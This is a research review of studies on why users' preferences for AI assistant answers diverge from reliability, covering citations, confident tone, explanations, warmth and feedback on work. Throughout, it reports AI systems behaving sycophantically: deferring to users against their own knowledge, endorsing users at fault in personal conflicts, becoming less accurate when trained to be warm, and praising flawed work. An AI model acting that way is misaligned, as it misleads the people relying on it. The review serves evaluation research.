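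In a further test, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. When they scrambled the words in the titles or put in wrong years, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. A believable but wrong past year lowered the preference more than an impossible future one. When they swapped the web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links, the preference fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and for two of the judges the drop was not significant. A person who clicked the links would notice the swap at once, so an LLM judge without access to the sources seems a poor substitute for a reader who checks them.

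### When users do not favour the best-grounded answer

In early 2023, the first search engines to write their own answers showed a strong conflict between usefulness and good citation. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Annotators rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative. They also measured citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement. Citing every web page for every sentence would give high recall but very low precision.

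On average, citation recall was 51.5 per cent and citation precision was 74.5 per cent. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. A correlation that strong was probably calculated from only four data points, the average for each engine, and the engines differed in many other ways. It does not show that a user choosing between two answers to the same question would prefer the one with worse citations.

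Liu and colleagues' explanation is that some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. The citation then nearly always supports the sentence, because the sentence came from that page. But copied sentences often do not fit the question or each other, so the answer is less useful. If they are right, users disliked these answers because they were stitched together from other pages, not because they were well cited.

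Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) varied this on purpose in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*. They were preparing a new feature for Rori, a WhatsApp chatbot that teaches maths to students in four African countries. They took 51 questions from 554 posts on a student discussion board. The questions were about facts and concepts, such as what a monomial is or how to multiply fractions. For each question, their software found the most similar section of an open prealgebra textbook, and GPT-3.5 wrote three answers.

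The three answers differed in how firmly Levonian and colleagues directed the model to use a textbook section. With no guidance, the model did not see the section. With low guidance, they told it that the section's examples and language might help, but only if relevant. With high guidance, they told it to use those examples and that language.

Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers from best to worst, considering whether each one answered the question and was correct. They ranked the low-guidance answers highest, and the high-guidance answers about the same as those written without the book. They then judged whether each answer was grounded, meaning that it or a paraphrase of it appeared in the textbook section. The high-guidance answers were the most grounded, while the low-guidance ones were not significantly more grounded than those written without the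 book. Groundedness therefore does not explain why the low-guidance answers ranked highest.

The high-guidance answers may have failed because the textbook section was often unhelpful, but the data did not support this explanation. Three members of the team judged that only a third of the sections contained even a partial answer, and a model that has to use an irrelevant section will probably stray from the question. Yet where raters preferred the low-guidance answer to the high-guidance one, the section was, if anything, slightly more relevant than elsewhere. This test was weak because the three judges agreed poorly on relevance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40), so the explanation may still be correct.

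The study is small, and no students took part. It also measured how closely an answer resembled one section of one book, so a correct explanation in the model's own words could count as ungrounded. In a preliminary test, Levonian and colleagues had told the model to repeat the student's question and then the most relevant paragraph. Those answers scored highest for groundedness on an automatic measure of shared words, although they did nothing to adapt the paragraph to the student. An evaluator who scores groundedness by overlap with the source will reward such copying, and users who dislike it may have good reason.

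### Assertive wording

An assertive tone can make people miss errors even when they are looking for them. When Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in ordinary ones, and fewer in cautious ones.

The crowdworkers were most clearly mistaken about the cautious answers. The researchers' own careful check found fewer factual errors in these than in the ordinary answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the crowdworkers marked more errors in them. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in the answers written in complicated language, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed.

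More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether people liked answers because they were assertive or thought them assertive because they were good. In a separate experiment, they estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any other kind of fault, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt had much smaller effects.

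A confident tone is a useful guide only if models sound confident only when they have grounds for it. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no relationship between the assertiveness of generated explanations and a measure of the model's internal certainty, with a correlation of 0.064. The automatic scores for assertiveness correlated at 0.55 with human readers' ratings, so the scoring does not explain the weak relationship.

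This matters most when the answer concerns someone's health. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study trusted inaccurate medical answers about as much as doctors' answers, but the study did not vary the tone, so it cannot show whether confident wording was the reason. Web search may not fully protect people. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could also search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but participants with the chatbot still did worse overall than those without AI.

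### Choosing an answer known to be false

In the studies so far, voters may have missed the errors. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) ruled out this explanation by telling people what was false before they chose. In its four experiments, American crowdworkers each compared five pairs of prepared ChatGPT responses.

In experiment A, participants chose between two versions of each response. One was plain. In the other, true statements were bold and underlined, false ones were grey and struck through, and opinions were unmarked. Experiment B began with the same choice. The chosen version then stayed on the screen, and participants had to say whether one of its sentences was true, false or not a factual claim. If they answered wrongly, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

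Experiment C used questions about recent events that ChatGPT could not know about. One response included an admission that ChatGPT might not know, and the other was a confident false answer. The instructions stated that one response was false. Experiment D added a true-or-false question and the same delay. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also had ChatGPT simulate each participant, matching their age, gender and education.

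| Experiment | Options | Question afterwards | Choices | People choosing the plain or false version | ChatGPT doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain or marked text | No | 370 | 60% | 55% |
| B | Plain or marked text | Yes | 375 | 51% | 31% |
| C | False answer or admission of ignorance | No | 355 | 70% | 29% |
| D | False answer or admission of ignorance | Yes | 400 | 68% | 13% |

The best-known figure is the one for experiment A, which the abstract gives as 61 per cent, but it is weak evidence that people prefer falsehoods. Both versions contained the same true and false statements, so participants were choosing a layout. Their comments fit this reading, describing the marked version as more convenient for checking facts and the plain one as neater and more pleasant to look at. On a five-point scale, they rated the importance of marking true and false sentences at 3.81 and their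 preference for no marking at 3.74. They seem to have wanted the information without the clutter, which a lighter form of marking might provide. In experiment B, where the marking could save participants a delay, the preference for plain text disappeared.

Experiments C and D are harder to explain away, because most people chose an answer after reading that it was false. Yet participants in experiment D said they valued accuracy. They rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. They also commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this gap between stated views and choices to people who believe in healthy food but order junk food.

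A simpler explanation is that participants had no stake in the answers. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work on questions they had not asked, and some may have picked the response that looked more like an answer. This would fit the low scores that raters gave refusals in Hosking and colleagues' study. The delay in experiment D was also a weak deterrent, because people who chose the false answer already knew it was false, and 85 per cent of them got the follow-up question right.

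The paper's tables contain some errors. A breakdown by gender assigns the 247 votes for the false answer in experiment C to the honest one, and two breakdowns for experiment D add up to 405 and 404 choices instead of 400. The first error is probably a labelling slip, since the main text and abstract agree and experiment D gave a similar result. Even so, a finding this surprising needs replication, preferably with people who have asked the question themselves and will act on the answer.

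### How explanations and sources affect reliance

Users' preferences matter less if they check answers before using them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 participants, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its reply could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. These features were varied independently and assigned at random, so the results show the features' effects, which the Search Arena votes cannot.

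The study measured how often participants gave Theta's answer as their own, and participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Justification rating when right | Justification rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
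| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed.

Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong, and people rated the explanations of wrong answers as highly as those of right ones. A developer with only these ratings could not have told right answers from wrong ones. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

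But sources also raised the ratings of wrong answers, from 2.81 to 3.90, even though people agreed with those answers less. The links made wrong answers seem better justified while helping some users reject them. Ratings can therefore rise while reliance falls, so a team that wants to know whether users are being misled has to look at what users do with the answers.

The best design depends on how often the assistant is right. Users made the fewest mistakes with sources alone when Theta was wrong, and with sources plus an explanation when it was right. On these figures, showing both produces more correct final answers than sources alone once the assistant is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Most current assistants would be right much more often than that on simple factual questions, although users might check less if they learned that the assistant was usually right.

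Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 did so in all four tasks that offered sources. When Theta was wrong, participants were right in 37.0 per cent of the cases where they had clicked and 24.2 per cent of those where they had not. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of this difference. In a smaller study by the same team, where participants thought aloud, the click rate was 63.8 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent in the online experiment. Annotators who know that someone is studying their judgement may likewise check more than ordinary users do.

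In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources, which is a sound reason. Twenty-nine said they had rejected it because there were no sources, and one called the missing links "a red flag". But the experiment assigned links to replies at random, so missing links were not a sign of a less accurate answer. Another 28 said they had rejected the answer because it lacked an explanation.

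Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half. Participants still agreed with these answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Nineteen participants commented on contradictions.

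All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might do harm by making a reply look trustworthy. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with more votes, which suggests that this risk is real. Randomly assigning supporting sources, irrelevant sources or no sources to the same answers would test it directly.

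### Results with newer models

The preference for longer answers is the best supported of these findings in studies of 2025 models. It appears in Search Arena and ResearchQA, but not among SciArena's researchers. Studies of 2025 models have produced conflicting results on the number of citations, and the result on irrelevant citations comes from a single analysis of about 800 conversations.

In 2026, Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, gave them a chatbot that was right on three, and let them check other sources. A browser extension recorded the pages each person visited, whereas earlier work had relied on self-reports. Many participants still accepted wrong answers, as in earlier studies. Some checked every time and others never did, and this depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the particular answer. Those who consulted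 a second AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers had fixed the chatbot's right and wrong answers in advance, so the study replicates the earlier finding about overreliance but doesn't test how newer models make mistakes.

The work on maths tutoring, assertive wording and marked falsehoods used models from 2023 or earlier, the medical study is from 2024, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. None of the newer studies described here repeats those experiments with a current model. Newer models make fewer simple factual errors, but users may be no better at noticing the ones that remain. Kim and colleagues' design would be easy to repeat, because they obtained the wrong answers by asking the model to explain why a false answer was correct. If current models argue more convincingly for a false answer, agreement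 with wrong answers could be higher than in 2024.

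## Separating agreement and warmth from accuracy

Users may also favour an assistant because it agrees with them or because it is friendly, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the parent in the lead example mentions the neighbour who has boiled his water for years. The assistant could disagree warmly, saying that it understands why this sounds reassuring but that boiling does not remove lead. It could also agree without warmth, saying flatly that the parent is right and boiled water is safe. If users only dislike a cold manner, a developer can fix the problem by changing the tone, but that will not be enough if they dislike disagreement itself.

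### One model with four personas

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their hidden instructions. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits, keep its position unless the user offered new evidence, and skip unnecessary praise. The soft-sycophantic persona had to start by agreeing, raise any concerns gently, and treat an objection as a strong reason to revise its view. The hard-sycophantic persona could never tell users they were wrong and had to defer to them even when that contradicted its own knowledge. The baseline persona had no such instructions.

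Naveed and Fain first tested the personas on published benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains general-knowledge questions that don't reveal what the user thinks. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The researchers also used 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing the same personal conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often a persona told both sides that they were not at fault.

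The last two columns of the table come from ratings by people who talked to the personas. They show how much higher each persona scored than the objective one on five-point scales, after adjustment for the topic and the participants' starting views.

| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
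| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The first two columns use different questions, so the objective persona did not become more accurate under pressure. The relevant comparison is within each column. The instructions left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged, so a developer who tested only with neutral questions could not have distinguished an assistant that holds to its answers from one that abandons nearly all of them.

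A single mild challenge would also have shown little. When the user merely suggested a wrong answer, the personas wrongly changed between 3.0 per cent (objective) and 9.7 per cent (hard-sycophantic) of their answers. When the user asked whether the assistant was sure, the range was 4.2 to 15.4 per cent. The effect was larger on TruthfulQA, probably in large part because the user persisted, though the questions also differed.

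Evaluators should score the final answer and not just count changes, because an assistant can change its answer and still finish with the right one. By the second turn of the TruthfulQA conversations, the objective persona had changed its answer at least once in 923 of 3,160 trials, but it finished with only about 570 wrong answers. In at least 350 trials, it changed its answer and still finished correctly, either by correcting an error or by returning to the right answer later.

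The ranking also depended on the kind of sycophancy. When users said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the baseline persona's comments became more positive in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. The figure was 90.4 per cent for the hard-sycophantic persona and 65.2 per cent for the objective one. The baseline persona was far better than the hard-sycophantic one at defending facts, but no better at avoiding extra praise for work that users said they liked.

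### Ratings from policy discussions

For the first user study, Naveed and Fain recruited 200 people in the United States and assigned each to one persona. Each participant discussed three proposals with that persona: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the assistant after each discussion.

Participants rated the objective persona 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. They rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. Its respect and satisfaction scores were significantly lower than those of all three others, while its trust score was significantly lower only than the baseline's. Participants liked the others more, but they did not dislike the objective persona, since all its averages were above the middle of the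 scale.

The wording of the respect question may have added to the difference. Participants rated whether the assistant had treated their viewpoint respectfully, and some people probably see a firm counterargument as disrespectful to their viewpoint even when it is polite.

Participants changed their opinion in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no detectable difference between personas. They lost confidence more often with the objective persona (13.9 per cent of discussions) than with the baseline (3.6 per cent), although the overall test across personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple outcomes. This loss of confidence is hard to call good or bad, because none of the three proposals has a correct answer and a person who hears a sound objection for the first time has reason to be less sure.

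### Feedback on emails

The second study had 198 new participants, who each wrote one email complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and another to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, asked their persona for feedback at least twice and revised the draft themselves. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which persona had helped.

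Emails improved by 0.30 points on average. After adjustment for first-draft quality, the four groups' final scores differed by at most 0.05 points. People using the objective persona added about 15 words to their emails, compared with seven for those using the soft-sycophantic persona, but their final emails were not detectably better.

Honest feedback may still be more useful than flattery. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the objective persona and the baseline ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points, and the upper end is more than half the average improvement. The task was also easy for many participants, 64 per cent of whom described their written English as advanced. Naveed and Fain suggest that a difference might appear on harder tasks, where people depend more on the feedback. Only the participants in the policy discussions rated their assistant, so the study can't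 show whether people resent criticism of their own drafts.

### Limits of the accuracy-approval comparison

The persona with the best accuracy under pressure had the lowest ratings, so the study shows a preference-reliability gap between systems. But the accuracy scores came from simulated arguments about facts, while the ratings came from discussions of policy, so Naveed and Fain say they cannot directly assess whether users would prefer less accurate responses.

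They also say they did not separate tone from agreement. Both sycophantic personas had instructions to be warm and supportive, while the objective persona had instructions to be direct, brief and sparing with praise. Participants may have objected to its opinions, its curtness or both.

Making the model more sycophantic than it already was did not detectably increase users' approval. Compared with the baseline, satisfaction was 0.17 points lower for the soft-sycophantic persona and 0.12 points lower for the hard-sycophantic one, and respect hardly differed. None of these differences was significant, but with about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

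One likely reason is that the baseline was already very agreeable. On three sets of questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Its satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement. The difficult trade-off therefore seems to be between the objective persona and the baseline, which was 22 points less accurate under pressure but got clearly higher ratings. The hard-sycophantic persona was another 51 points less accurate than the baseline with no measurable gain in ratings, so even a developer who cares only about approval has no evident reason to go that far.

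### Advice about personal conflicts

Other experiments have tested whether people like being told they are right in quarrels with friends, relatives and housemates. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants.

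Their measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action, out of all replies that either explicitly affirm it or explicitly decline to. Excluding replies that took no clear position removed most of the data in two of the three collections. The median model had 885 usable replies to 3,027 general requests for advice, and 1,432 to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they tried various ways of counting the unclear replies, and models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

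The paper's best-known figure is that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models. The models' rate would be 58% if that increase is relative and 87% if it is in percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the paper's chart as showing individual models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate, which fits only the percentage-point interpretation.

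The other collections lead to the same conclusion. Models sided with the user in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts to the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human rate there is zero by construction, so a relative increase cannot be calculated. Models had an endorsement rate of 47 per cent for the harmful actions, and the chart gives no human rate. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49, so the headline figure is almost certainly in percentage points.

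*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, in Scientific American, describes a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view. But on general advice, the models endorsed the user's action more than twice as often as people did. The average of 49 is also a poor summary because it combines an ordinary human comparison with one where the human rate is zero and another where the chart shows no human rate.

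### Effects on users and on their ratings

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from the Reddit forum for which the community had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

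| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, two tones | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, two stated sources | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the competence and integrity of the sycophantic version more. The effects on their own judgement were smaller but still present when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had settled views about it. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75 per cent of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsement.

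High ratings did not simply reflect influence, however. In the second experiment, participants read the same reply, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had. Those who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the reply changed their view of the conflict. An assistant can therefore receive lower ratings and still influence people about as much.

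Participants often described sycophantic replies as objective, fair or honest, which helps explain why they trusted those replies. Those who thought their adviser more objective were also more affected by its agreement. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If this is common, asking users whether an assistant is biased will mainly show whether it agreed with them.

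The choice of comparison model weakens the finding about ratings. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other model to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They told neither model to work out who had behaved badly. A participant who had done nothing wrong could still face eight rounds of condemnation from the second model, and would have good reason to rate it poorly.

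The experiments therefore compare endorsement with disapproval, without a balanced adviser. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as a sign of approval. That is a fair practical reason, but it means the experiments don't test the choice developers actually face, between a sycophantic model and one that asks what the other person said and then gives a considered opinion.

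### Why social advice often has no accuracy score

Nobody can check whether someone was right to leave a cousin off a wedding list in the way an evaluator can check whether boiling water removes lead. The assistant has only one side of the story, the answer depends on what people in that family or culture expect of each other, and even the result of an apology may not show whether the person owed one.

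The Reddit verdicts are the closest thing to a reference answer in this research. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, participants rated the sycophantic reply, which contradicted the verdict, more highly than the critical reply, which agreed with it. This is a gap between preference and reliability if the stated measure of reliability is agreement with the Reddit community. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline for the models, but they warn that both their sources and their participants probably reflect American norms.

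The live chats had no reference answer. Being less willing to apologise is a harm when the user was at fault, but could be a benefit when the user had been blaming themselves for someone else's behaviour. The experiment shows that sycophantic replies change people's judgement and that people rate those replies highly. This is related to the preference-reliability gap, but the experiment doesn't measure that gap because it doesn't measure how often the preferred reply was wrong.

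Evaluators can still test some social advice without a reference answer, as Naveed and Fain do with pairs of opposing accounts of the same conflict. An assistant that clears both sides may well be adjusting its verdict to whoever is asking. A single case doesn't prove this, because some quarrels have no guilty party. But the rate of clearing both sides rose from 19 per cent with the objective persona to 63 per cent with the hard-sycophantic one, and the quarrels can't explain the rise because they were the same for both.

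### Models trained to be warm

A friendly manner could also make an assistant less accurate without anyone intending it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used five models: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, one of Mistral and one of Qwen. They define warmth as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability.

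The researchers took real conversations between people and AI models and rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained each model further on these replies, then compared it with its original version on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They generated and scored more than 400,000 responses, according to the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

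The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, a relative increase of about 60 per cent because the original models had made few errors on some tasks. In one example from the press release, the original model's answer confirmed that the Apollo moon landings were real, while the warm model's answer referred to differing opinions.

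The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals when the user included a false belief with the question. A test of bare questions would therefore underestimate the problem among people who come to an assistant upset or misinformed.

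The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. The press release gives it as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which is a different and much smaller claim. For ordinary questions, the average of 7.4 points is the better guide, because it comes from a model that covers all five systems and all four tasks. The average increase exceeds 10 points when the user also expresses sadness or a false belief.

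Further training can make a model less accurate whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold versions made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79 per cent of conditions. The training process alone therefore does not explain the warm versions' loss of accuracy.

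A loss of general ability does not explain the increase in errors either. The warm and original models scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the warm version of the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. As with Naveed and Fain's personas, the change was largely invisible on ordinary benchmarks. The warm models' replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

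These results do not show that friendly answers have to be less accurate. The warm training examples included validating language, so the models may have learned to agree with users while learning to be kind to them. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected something like this, since people often avoid contradicting each other to preserve a relationship, and models learn from what people write. Training on affectionate replies that firmly correct mistakes might have a different effect. When the researchers instructed three models to be warmer without retraining them, accuracy also tended to fall, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

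The study shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but it did not test whether users prefer warmer replies. People rated some of the replies, but only to confirm that the warm models sounded warmer. The results would indicate a gap between preference and reliability only if users also preferred the warm models, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Whether tone or agreement earns approval

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment tested agreement and warmth separately by presenting each verdict in two tones, one neutral and machine-like, the other informal and personal, like a message from a close friend. Participants rated the endorsing replies higher for quality and were more willing to use the model again after reading them. After correction for multiple outcomes, tone had no significant effect on either rating or on participants' views of the conflict. On this evidence, people reward agreement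 much more than friendliness.

Tone did matter for one outcome, trust in the model's integrity. The estimated effect of agreement was 0.61 points, and its interaction with a warm tone was −0.57. Read in the usual way, these estimates mean that agreement increased this kind of trust when the tone was neutral but barely did when it was warm. The interaction's confidence interval only just excludes zero, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

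Sun and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a separate experiment in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adapted its opinion to the user's or kept a balanced view, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Adapting to the user made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when the tone was neutral, but had the opposite effects when it was complimentary.

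Sun and Wang's explanation is that people accept one pleasant signal at face value but become suspicious when several arrive together. They see agreement from a matter-of-fact assistant as an independent opinion, but suspect a sales pitch when it comes with compliments. Obvious sycophancy may therefore be less dangerous than the subtle kind, because users can discount gushing praise but have little reason to question a sober reply that agrees with them.

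The experiment also had a fairer comparison than the live chats about personal conflicts, because the chatbot that did not adapt was even-handed rather than hostile. But views on self-driving cars are a matter of opinion, so Sun and Wang could not test whether people trusted a false answer more. They also found that compliments increased trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social partner, which suggests that warmth has some appeal of its own.

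Naveed and Fain's results are compatible with this but do not confirm it. Their two sycophantic personas were both warm and agreeable, the combination that Sun and Wang would expect to arouse suspicion. Participants were slightly less satisfied with them than with the baseline, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The objective persona's low ratings could come from its disagreement, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests, from its lack of compliments, or from both.

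A factual question would allow a cleaner test. The parent could wrongly state that boiling removes lead, then receive at random a warm correction, a neutral correction, a warm agreement or a neutral agreement. Each parent would rate the reply they received, so accuracy and approval would be measured on the same text. If parents rated the warm correction as highly as the warm agreement, developers could keep the accuracy and change the tone. If they rated it lower, they would be penalising the disagreement itself, and developers would have to decide how much approval to give up.

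The test should also run for longer than one sitting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants. As the title indicates, the harm was to users' dealings with other people. Someone who finds a friend more tiring after weeks of easy agreement from a chatbot may still rate the chatbot highly.

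## Testing assistants that comment on people's work

Suppose the parent with the old pipes drafts a notice advising the neighbours to boil their tap water, and asks for comments. One assistant praises the clear layout and suggests a friendlier opening. Another points out that boiling does not remove lead, so the main advice is wrong. The parent hoped to print the notice that evening, so would probably be happier with the first set of comments.

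Feedback assistants are harder to evaluate than assistants that answer questions. People often ask for comments because they can't see what is wrong with their work, and they have to judge those comments with the same knowledge that produced the mistake. They have also put effort into the work and may be graded on it, so they have a reason to want praise. *SlideItRight* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who could not tell whether the AI "was being nice to me" or the answers were actually good.

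Users have the advantage of knowing what they wrote or said. In *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026), trainee therapists could submit practice sessions for AI comments. They complained about transcription errors, which they could recognise because they had been in the conversation. They would have found it harder to judge whether the advice on showing empathy was sound. Users' complaints are therefore probably a better guide to groundedness than to accuracy.

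### Four outcomes

An evaluation should separately measure whether the comments are correct, whether the user likes them, whether the work improves, and whether the user later does better without help.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models missed real errors in students' work or reported errors that did not exist. An evaluator who checks only the assistant's comments will not find the errors it missed. The assistant that praised the notice could score perfectly on such a check, because the layout was clear. An expert has to mark the work independently and count both the errors the assistant missed and those it invented.

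*Feedback That Clicks* (Sirnoorkar and Rebello, 2025) describes a physics exercise in which an AI's comment was true but inadequate. Students had to explain what the slope of a graph of gravitational potential energy against distance represents. One student thought the energy fell with distance. The AI corrected this but did not point out that the student had missed the answer, gravitational force.

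How much people like an assistant's comments is the easiest outcome to measure, by asking them to rate comments or choose between them. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) distinguishes how useful students find comments from how factually accurate the comments are, and measures accuracy.

To test whether the work improves, someone has to grade the first and final drafts without knowing who commented on them, as in Naveed and Fain's email-writing task. A better final draft does not show that the writer learned anything. A parent writing a notice could paste in a corrected sentence and make the same mistake in the next notice. Testing for learning requires a comparison group and a new task done without the assistant, preferably some weeks later.

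### Choosing between anonymous comments

In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026) showed students three unlabelled sets of comments on their own coursework, side by side. One came from GPT-4, one from a small version of Llama 3.1 that can run on a laptop, and one from a teaching assistant or instructor. Both models had the same instructions, including the marking criteria, and could draw on course material. Each student picked a favourite and explained why.

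| Course | Students | Chose small model | Chose large model | Chose human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computer science | 176 | 54.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% |
| Operating systems | 80 | 61.3% | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| Writing about AI | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The students also scored all three sets from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on six scales, including readability, helpfulness and overall quality. In the operating systems course, the scores matched the choices. The small model's comments scored best on every scale, with significant differences for readability, actionability and overall quality. In the introductory course, the human comments were the most readable, averaging 1.83, but the fewest students chose them. The small model's comments tended to score best on the other scales. In the writing course, the instructor's comments scored best on every scale.

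These quality scores record the same students' opinions in more detail. Scores that match the choices show that the students were consistent, but not that the comments they preferred were correct.

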